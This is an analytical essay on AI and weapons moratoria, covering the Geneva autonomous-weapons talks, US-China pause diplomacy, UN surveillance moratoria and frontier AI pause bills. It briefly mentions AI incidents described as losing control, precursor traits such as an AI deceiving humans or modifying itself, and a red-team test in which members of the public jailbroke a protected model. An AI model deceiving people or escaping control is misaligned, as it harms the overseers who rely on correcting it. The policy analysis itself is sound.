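### Autonomous weapons

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to declare national moratoria on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He wanted them to stop testing, producing, transferring and using such weapons, among other things, until they had agreed on an international framework. Like Kaye six years later, he could only recommend a moratorium, not impose one.

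Heyns asked each state to stop first and look for an agreement afterwards. In the frontier race table, a state that stops alone gets −5, the worst payoff. No major military power declared the moratorium he wanted.

But governments did take the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and now has 128 parties. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* notes that their mandate specified no outcome beyond a better understanding of the weapons. A formal group of experts started work in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. By March 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was warning that technological developments would overtake the talks, according to Reuters (2026).

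At the experts' final session in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the draft, including requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that humans review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarises a *Washington Post* investigation that found each country had brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

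The 128 parties met in November to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that most were in favour, but the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey to the states that resisted binding rules. The US asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

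The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty. Early in the week, most states supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both were gone.

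On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will be binding. A group of experts will report back in 2028. Countries that wanted a treaty accepted the agreement because they feared getting nothing. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026).

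### What reciprocity explains about the Geneva talks

Reciprocity helps explain who wanted a treaty. About 100 states supported binding rules on autonomous weapons. Many of them had few advanced weapons, so they had little to give up and would be safer if stronger countries accepted limits. The roughly 90 governments that apparently lack spyware also had little to give up, but only Costa Rica's called for a moratorium. A likely reason is that other states' weapons threaten a country more than those states' surveillance of their own people does.

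Reciprocity does less to explain why the US and Russia resisted. If their payoffs resembled those in the frontier race table, each should have been willing to accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the other. Instead, the two military rivals both worked to prevent limits that would have applied to them both.

The American case rests partly on doubts that other states would reciprocate. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US delegates regularly argue that fixed standards of human control could put their forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who face no such limits. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the State Department feared a treaty would hobble the countries that complied with it. These are good reasons not to stop alone, but weaker reasons to reject a treaty that would also bind Russia, unless Washington expects Russia to cheat.

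Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports a similar argument from a Chinese expert named Jin, about a separate, non-binding text. Jin says secrecy makes rules on military AI very hard to verify, and that governments worry that rivals would benefit from the rules without following them. Jin calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. On this view, a government has to choose between racing and stopping alone, because joint restraint is not a realistic option.

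Alternatively, the major powers may value their own weapons more than they fear each other's. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) argues that they put innovation, military advantage and great-power status first. *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) points out that Russia has used semi-autonomous systems in Ukraine. The US regards itself as the leader in military technology, and the leader gives up more under an equal limit. If this is the explanation, better inspections would not change their minds, because their interests look more like the surveillance table than the race.

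The September cuts support the second explanation, at least for the US. American diplomats removed several provisions similar to ones in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, so the US already had such rules but did not want to be obligated to other countries to follow them. It was also revising the directive at the time. A government that mainly feared cheating would more likely have asked for stronger checks.

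The consensus rule made blocking easy, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In 1995, under the same rule, the convention's parties adopted a binding ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which few armies depended on.

Some campaigners now want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and most countries have joined that treaty, but the US, Russia and China have not. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave it, citing the Russian threat. They had accepted a ban that did not bind Russia only as long as they thought it was safe to do so. A frontier AI pause without China or the US would have the same weakness from the start.

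### Washington's objection to a pause

On 8 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was due to lead the American side in talks with China on AI later that month. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), which quotes him, suggests that Chinese cooperation might change the administration's mind, but acknowledges that it might not. The think tank wants the two governments to discuss slowing down.

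Bessent's remark leaves open what the United States would do if China paused. In the frontier race table, it would keep racing, because racing alone is worth 3 and a joint pause is worth 0. But suppose the administration wanted to race only to avoid falling behind, so that racing alone was worth −1. Then it would race if China raced and pause if China paused. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is much easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, because each side only needs confidence that the other will stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side also needs a reason not to cheat.

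On 13 September, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). This points towards the harder version of the problem, because a president who believes it has a reason to continue even if China stops, and perhaps a stronger one. The remark also implies that winning would be permanent, which weakens the threat to resume racing after a breach, since the state that broke the pause might already have won.

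But the administration has restricted AI without waiting for China. In June, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without any matching step by China. The Center for American Progress says the government's unpublished licensing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, so Chinese models face fewer American restrictions than American ones do. These measures cover only finished models, so they set the US back less in a race than a pause would.

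### The September proposals and China's answers

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the previous official talks had taken place two years earlier.

Before the September talks, the US suggested that American and Chinese AI laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. The think tank considered self-policing insufficient and proposed an "AI red phone" for the two governments to warn each other of urgent safety problems as they happened.

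Notification is easier to agree on than a pause because neither side has to stop anything. Each side benefits from hearing about the other's accidents, and the main drawback is having to reveal some of its own weaknesses. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They signed their first treaty limiting missile defences the following year. A warning system can come before limits, but it does not slow development by itself.

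China set out its conditions in a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which observers widely read as a signal for the talks. It wanted both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the US to show that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The post also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress argues that the US already largely meets the second condition, since it has restricted American companies' models and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

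The condition about competition is harder to meet, because the same model can be both a security threat and a commercial rival. Beijing has reason to suspect that American proposals would use security concerns as cover for commercial aims. Dario Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown but also supported continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

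ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests that China may see such deals as a covert way to contain it, and compares this with China's nuclear policy, in which Beijing appears to be racing for parity before it will negotiate limits. The trailing state in the example likewise refuses a joint pause because the pause would keep it in second place. Relaxing chip controls in exchange for a pause might make the pause more attractive to China, but it would also help China catch up if the pause failed.

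On 8 December, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it would support cooperative measures to slow AI, after Amodei backed a global, verifiable pause that included China. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China had noted the remarks. She said China supported detailed discussions and practical cooperation on AI safety at the UN and in other multilateral forums, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). She also called for timely improvements in measures to stop AI "getting out of control", as translated in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

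Mao neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Bessent's claim that the Chinese "won't pause" goes further than what Beijing has said in public, although Mao's answer does not commit China to slowing down. Each government can cite the other's silence as a reason to continue AI development.

### When a state fears its own models

If either government believed that its own AI development was too dangerous, it would not need a promise from the other before stopping. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against accidental nuclear escalation because both thought it would be devastating. An accidental launch would also have endangered the country that made it, so each had reason to take precautions whatever the other did.

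The Carnegie Endowment applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that the US and China should care far more about both getting better at building AI safely than about agreeing to do the same things, and it recommends that they share some information about threats and safety methods. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the US might benefit even if it published alone, because safer Chinese models would also reduce the danger to Americans.

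How much a government gains when others stop depends partly on whose models it fears. The Center for American Progress believes that Chinese leaders probably worry most about an American laboratory rushing out a model that nobody can control, and feel more confident about their own companies. In the example, this raises the harm to China from the other state's activity but not from its own. China would then want an American pause more, but would have no new reason to pause itself.

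Evidence about accidents could change that. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the US can influence China by honestly showing what it has observed, and she considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control might look like. The Center for American Progress suggests opening the talks with a technical briefing on the attack. If the briefing persuaded Chinese officials that their own laboratories could have the same accident, it might do more to bring about a pause than a promise of American restraint would. If they concluded instead that OpenAI had been careless, it would only confirm their fear of American companies.

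A halt based on this kind of fear can also be short. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after the July incidents, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Neither needed its competitors' agreement to stop or to resume.

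## Vague conditions for starting and lifting a halt

After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for itself when its safeguards were strong enough to resume training. A government that followed the UN's 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk AI would have had the same freedom. The moratorium was to last until "adequate safeguards" existed, and nobody had the job of deciding what was adequate.

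To carry out a halt, a government needs to know what it covers, when it starts, what ends it and who decides. If the scope is unclear, a government can keep using a system and claim the halt doesn't cover it. If the start is unclear, the halt may never begin. If the condition for lifting it is unclear, some governments can resume early, and others have a reason not to join because they fear the halt will never end. If nobody has the authority to decide, each government settles these questions for itself.

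### Two clauses from 2021

In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for two kinds of moratorium. The general one would halt the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights "unless and until adequate safeguards" are in place.

She did not say how to tell when a risk is high, but she listed sectors that regulators should deal with first, including policing, national security, employment, health care, education and finance. One government could read the clause as covering most AI in schools and banks, and another as covering only a handful of police tools. AI also has no generally accepted definition, according to a footnote.

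The word "unless" also makes the start uncertain, because a government that considers its safeguards adequate has nothing to halt. Any country with a data protection law could argue that its safeguards are adequate. Bachelet suggested that courts, parliaments and regulators share oversight of AI, but she did not make any of them responsible for lifting the moratorium.

Elsewhere in the same report, she set a much stricter standard, calling for moratoria on potentially high-risk technology until it was certain that its use "cannot violate human rights". Hardly any police equipment could meet that standard, because officers can misuse even basic tools such as notebooks. A government that wanted to lift a moratorium would quote the clause about adequate safeguards, while its critics would quote the stricter one.

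Her clause on remote biometric recognition in public spaces is more detailed. It covers use but not sale. The halt lasts "at least until" the responsible authorities can show that they comply with privacy and data protection standards, and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory impacts. They must also carry out five recommendations from the High Commissioner's 2020 report on technology and protests, which include independent oversight and human rights due diligence. The burden of proof therefore falls on the authorities, as it fell on the fishing states in the driftnet resolutions. But "at least" means a government could meet every condition and still not know whether it may resume use.

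### A police van outside a station

Suppose city police park a camera van outside a railway station and compare every passing face with a watchlist of wanted people. The numbers here are invented. In one day the software scans 50,000 faces. Ten belong to people on the watchlist, and the software flags eight of them. It also wrongly flags about 50 other people, or one in every 1,000.

The software was right about 99.9% of the people who were not on the list, but 50 of its 58 alerts, or 86%, were wrong. The police could cite the first figure and a civil liberties group the second, and Bachelet's clause does not specify which one shows whether there is a significant accuracy problem.

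Suppose the force buys better software, which produces only five false alerts a day. Of the 50,000 passers-by, 5,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and two of the five false alerts involve them. The false alert rate is then one in 2,500 for the minority and one in 15,000 for everybody else, a sixfold difference. But with so few alerts, two or more would involve the minority by chance alone about 8% of the time. The police would need many more days of data to show that the software does not discriminate, and the clause sets no minimum amount.

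Whether software passes a test also depends on the test conditions. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software used by London's police. At one setting, it found about one false alert per 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about one per 50,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. A force could pass a test with a short watchlist and then use a long one in its operations.

It is also unclear whether the clause covers officers who search the station's recordings the next day, because Bachelet's own example elsewhere in the report was "remote real-time facial recognition", or whether a privately owned station concourse is a public space. The clause requires the authorities to "demonstrate" compliance but doesn't specify to whom, so the ministry that paid for the van could accept the force's own report.

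A more exact version might read:

> From 1 January 2028, no public authority may use software that compares the faces of more than 100 people an hour in a place open to the public with a database, whether live or from recordings. The national data protection authority may lift this halt for a particular system if an accredited laboratory has found that it gives no more than one false alert per 10,000 faces in any main ethnic group. The laboratory must have tested the system on at least 100,000 faces from each group, with the settings and watchlist size that the police will use. The authority must publish its decision within six months of receiving the results, and anyone may appeal to a court. The halt ends on 31 December 2032 unless parliament extends it.

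At the permitted rate, a sample of 100,000 faces would produce about ten false alerts, while a rate of one in 2,500 would produce about 40, so the laboratory could tell the two rates apart. If this larger test confirmed the minority's error rate outside the station, the van could not be deployed.

Each addition would give some governments a new reason to refuse.

| Addition | Who might object | Likely reason |
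|---|---|---|
| Threshold: more than 100 people an hour, live or recorded | EU members | EU law bans most live use by police but lets them search recordings under certain conditions |
| Test: the same error limit for every ethnic group | France | French law restricts the collection of ethnic data |
| Deadline: systems off by 1 January 2028 | Britain and China | Their police already use live facial recognition |
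| Judge: a data protection authority, with appeal to a court | The United States; China and Russia | The US has no national authority of this kind, and the other two would be unlikely to let an independent body overrule their police |

Human rights groups might object to the test as well. Bachelet worried about wrong matches, but also that remote recognition lets the authorities identify and track people in public. Better software makes the second problem worse. A force that passed the test could lawfully record everyone who used the station, so the more exact clause might end the halt while one of the main reasons for it remained.

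### The same questions for frontier AI

The best-known call for a pause on frontier AI is an open letter organised in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Its central request was that all laboratories immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

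In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) then proposed a treaty to implement such a prohibition. In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026).

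| Text | What it covers | Start | End | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Immediately | After at least six months | Nobody named |
| Statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No date | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | When the treaty takes effect | When superintelligence can be developed safely | A council led by the US and China |
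| The Act's pause | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | At once | When a new federal department is fully staffed and has set clear rules | The new department, in effect |
| The Act's ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | When the Act becomes law | Never | The new department, and the courts |

The operations in the table are the basic arithmetic steps that computers carry out while training a model.

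The 2023 letter set a clear start for the pause but left its scope uncertain, because there was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which could be read as compliance or coincidence. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed a moratorium.

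The signatories of the 2025 statement did set a condition for lifting the prohibition, but it is hard to tell how anyone would know it had been met. They did not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether the Chinese public has to agree as well as the American public. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests surveying AI experts in both countries about the risks and the best remedies, but expects that a survey today would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. If so, the prohibition would last a long time. Many signatories would be content with that, but a government that hopes to benefit from AI would not.

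Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used numerical limits to define the scope of their halt. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Even an exact limit can become less effective as training methods improve, because developers can build more capable models with the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts some research and allows governments to change the limits.

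Their lifting conditions are much less exact. Finke quotes three: an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligence work, "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution". These are hardly clearer than Bachelet's condition of adequate safeguards. The important difference is that the draft gives somebody the authority to interpret its conditions. However, the council's first members would be the United States and China. If both had to agree before the halt was lifted, the country that was behind could refuse until it had caught up.

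### The "precursor" traits

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed before their bill reached Congress. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed banning systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Three weeks later, Stan described the threshold as exceeding human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that only matches human performance on many tasks would meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

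The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, quotes another, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A system with even one of these traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that built it.

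Reason objects that today's models already qualify. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. The evaluation group METR had also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

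This is a good objection to the drafting, although it may not trouble the sponsors. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but he and Sanders clearly want to stop the leading laboratories. But if the permanent ban on precursor traits already covers the strongest models, the temporary pause loses much of its purpose, because the ban would still apply to a company's best model after the new department had written its rules.

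A government can interpret a vague UN recommendation like Bachelet's in its own favour without penalty. But under the Act, prosecutors and courts would interpret the vaguely worded traits, recklessness would be enough for a conviction, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A cautious company would therefore avoid anything the traits might cover. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what is forbidden, so the sponsors could lose the ban because of this wording.

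The Act's "fully staffed" condition for ending the pause depends on whoever runs the government, even though it looks easier to check. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing minimal rules.

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres with a much clearer condition for lifting it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, it would end only when Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Anyone can check whether such a law exists, but the test doesn't measure safety, because a bad law could also end the moratorium.

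Companies' voluntary promises to halt were vague about when a halt would start. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, but each company would have judged for itself when that had happened.

### Does clearer wording win more support?

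Vagueness does not seem to explain why the surveillance moratoria failed, since the Human Rights Council endorsed neither Bachelet's general clause nor her detailed one on biometric recognition. The EU's precise ban on live police use of biometric recognition did become law, but governments could also see from its precise exceptions which uses they could keep.

The American bills also suggest that clear conditions are not enough to secure a halt. The data centre moratorium bill specified when the halt would end, yet six months later Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry and that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass. A better definition is also unlikely to win over President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according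 to Roll Call.

Some potential supporters thought the bill went too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, opposed a permanent ban by one country. He thought a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for years, until there were "much better ideas about regulation and alignment". The bill's ban has no lifting condition, and his condition for lifting a pause is very loose.

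Treaties are better evidence because states signed them. Finke examined how the main agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defences, biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer can end. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once states have achieved its purpose. Most of the clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, had a 15-year term and the usual "supreme interests" exit clause, with six months' notice. After about 14 years, any party could end the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty with two years' notice and no stated reason, and Japan did.

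States therefore accept binding limits without a test for lifting them. The comparison is imperfect, since the drafters of a treaty against biological weapons had no reason to plan for such weapons becoming acceptable, while a moratorium is temporary by definition. But several of these treaties were precise about what they restricted. The Washington treaty limited the displacement of warships and the calibre of their guns, and START contained detailed technical requirements. The 1991 driftnet resolution also had a firm starting date and no lifting condition, and the Pacific fleets stopped driftnet fishing.

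A halt can therefore work even if the condition for lifting it is vague. Vagueness about what the halt covers probably does more harm, because governments cannot tell whether another state is breaking its promise, and so cannot make their own restraint depend on that state's compliance.

### Four criteria for lifting a halt

Finke asks how governments could do better than these treaties if they capped the computing power used to train AI. They would raise the cap in steps, each time some "relaxation condition" was met. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

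- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the risks really have fallen enough, even if companies try to meet it without reducing the risks.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, from evidence that all the parties trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

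His ratings show that no condition does well on all four.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
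| A condition that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Conditions for lifting a halt are harder to verify when they track safety more accurately. Anybody can check a date, but the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and companies can spend the time before it preparing to speed up. Governments actually care about progress in safety research, but it is hard to measure. Counting incidents is a compromise, but somebody who wanted to keep the halt in place could cause incidents on purpose.

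Even a test that looks objective can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had agreed to raise the cap once a model withstood 3,000 hours of testing, this model would have met the condition.

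Accuracy also conflicts with sovereignty. A council of scientists might judge the risks better than politicians would, but a government more worried about unemployment than about rogue AI could disagree with the council's verdict and resent being bound by it. Finke expects some governments to refuse to join for this reason.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The order depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That is reasonable for governments already prepared to sign such an agreement, but not for Washington in 2026, where the president is more worried about losing the AI race. Less fearful governments would probably insist more on a way out and on clear tests.

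Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, such as a country outside the agreement beginning to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about that long.

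One weakness of this plan is that the halt ends unless the parties agree to extend it. A state that wanted to resume would only have to reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. The 1989 driftnet resolution had the opposite default, so states that wanted to fish had to persuade the others. For frontier AI, that stricter default would be safer, but a government that doubts the danger would be less likely to accept it.

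### Vague wording as the price of agreement

Diplomats argue, with good reason, that states would often have signed only a vague text. The best example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which left exact limits to the later Montreal Protocol because governments were not yet sure what to restrict. If negotiators had insisted on exact limits in 1985, they might have failed to agree on a treaty.

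Finke borrows from this example but changes the order. The ozone layer was thinning slowly, so states had time to study the problem before restricting anything. AI is developing much faster, so he would impose restrictions first and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be settled later.

Postponing a question works better when somebody has to come back to it. The Vienna Convention provided for further protocols, and Finke's organisation would have five years to propose its conditions. Bachelet's general clause provided for no conference to define "high risk" and set no deadline for doing so.

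She also had less need to be vague than a treaty negotiator, because no government had to approve her text. She could have proposed an error limit for facial recognition, a date, and someone to judge whether the limit had been met, and let governments say which of these they rejected. She may have preferred general wording because she was writing for almost 200 countries with very different laws, and about technology that was changing quickly. But with such general wording, governments never had to say whether they objected to the halt itself or only to its terms.

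## What companies stand to lose

Some governments may have objected to the halt itself because it would have cost their companies money. Nick Dearden, director of the campaign group Global Justice Now, made this accusation in July 2019, just after the Human Rights Council passed over Kaye's call for a moratorium. "There is too much self-interest to actually take this seriously," he told Computer Weekly. He blamed countries that profited from selling surveillance technology as well as those that used it for repression.

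Governments would want to buy these tools even if every vendor lost money. The sellers' interest is financial, so it is easier to measure than the governments'. If sellers' financial interest were the main obstacle, moratoria should be hardest to achieve where the industry is largest.

### How an industry can prevent a halt

Lobbying is the most direct method. In 2022 OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk under the planned AI Act, according to documents obtained by *Time* magazine. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's own influence is hard to judge. NSO has had less success with lobbying. It hired American lobbyists after the Commerce Department blacklisted it, but it was still on the list in May 2026.

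Companies have less need to lobby when governments already value their exports and jobs. In 2018 nine EU governments, including those of Sweden, Italy and the United Kingdom, opposed separate EU export controls on surveillance technology, arguing in a leaked paper that the controls would put European companies at a disadvantage. The rules the EU adopted in 2021 were weaker than the European Commission's original proposal. The leaked paper documents the governments' commercial motive, although they were opposing licensing rules rather than a halt.

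A state may also depend on a supplier. Germany's federal criminal police spent years developing software to hack suspects' phones, found it too limited, and bought a version of Pegasus from NSO in 2019. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments' reliance on these companies plausibly makes them less willing to impose a halt, but nobody has shown that it decided a government's position.

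Companies can also move to another country. In 2019 Tal Dilian, the founder of the spyware group Intellexa, showed a *Forbes* reporter a van full of surveillance equipment in Cyprus. Cypriot police seized the van and opened an investigation, and Intellexa moved its main operations to Greece. A Greek court later convicted people over Intellexa's Predator spyware, so the move did not put the company beyond the law. The evidence that AI companies would move is mostly threats. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave.

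Finally, companies can offer to regulate themselves. NSO published a human rights policy in September 2019, about three months after Kaye's report. Kaye had already written that spyware companies had disclosed no "instances of meaningful action", and that it was hard to avoid concluding that their self-regulation "lacks substance". The Pegasus revelations of 2021 gave little reason to revise that view. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the most general AI models instead of binding rules. France had a promising AI company to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The proposal failed, and the AI Act imposed binding duties on those models.

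Companies, or governments acting on their behalf, have therefore used all these methods, with mixed success. The claim that they kept a surveillance moratorium off the UN's agenda remains unproven. No government ever put such a moratorium to a vote, so there was no public contest that could have shown the industry's influence.

### A small trade

NSO, the best-known spyware company, had revenue of roughly $240 million in 2020. Its executives told an American court in 2025 that it had since been losing money. Paragon, which makes the spyware Graphite, reportedly sold for $500 million, with up to $400 million more if it met its targets. Estimates for the whole industry are much less reliable. In 2022 Ronan Farrow of the *New Yorker* estimated it at $12 billion, which probably covers far more than phone-hacking software.

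The British figures are small too. Between 2015 and July 2019, the United Kingdom licensed £75 million of spyware and surveillance technology for export, or about £17 million a year. That was about £3 in every £100,000 of Britain's total exports, which were around £600 billion a year. The true share may be higher, because open licences, which allow repeated shipments, have no stated value. Even so, it is hard to believe that any British government rejected a moratorium to protect so little trade.

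Britain nevertheless took political risks for these sales. Computer Weekly found that Britain had licensed the sale of surveillance equipment to Macedonia while that country was running an illegal surveillance programme. Either officials did not look closely, or they wanted something other than the money, such as good relations with another country's security services.

The facial recognition market is harder to measure, because national statistics do not count it separately and most companies sell the technology as part of something larger. Commercial forecasters tend to put the world market at several billion dollars a year, but they seldom publish enough of their methods for anyone to check the figure. Audited accounts are more reliable. SenseTime, a Chinese company that made its name in facial recognition, reported revenue of 4.7 billion yuan (about $730 million) in 2021, less than half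 of which came from the division that serves city authorities. By 2024 the company earned most of its revenue from generative AI.

The calls to halt these industries failed even though the industries are small, so their economic weight is unlikely to have been the main reason. There is still good reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because, as Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a small group with a lot at stake can organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. A moratorium would have taken away nearly all of a spyware vendor's revenue, so vendors had a strong reason to fight it.

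Israel is the best place to test whether governments reject moratoria to protect companies, because its spyware industry is unusually important and well connected. Yet the vendors apparently could not stop the Israeli government from closing most of their potential markets in 2021, when the US blacklisting of NSO gave the government a diplomatic reason to do so. Most other governments had no large spyware company to protect, and they did not support a moratorium either.

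### The stakes in frontier AI

Frontier AI is a much bigger business than spyware. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an amended securities filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, it takes in as much every 31 hours as NSO did in all of 2020. Its revenue for the quarter was also higher than Farrow's estimate for the entire spyware industry in a year.

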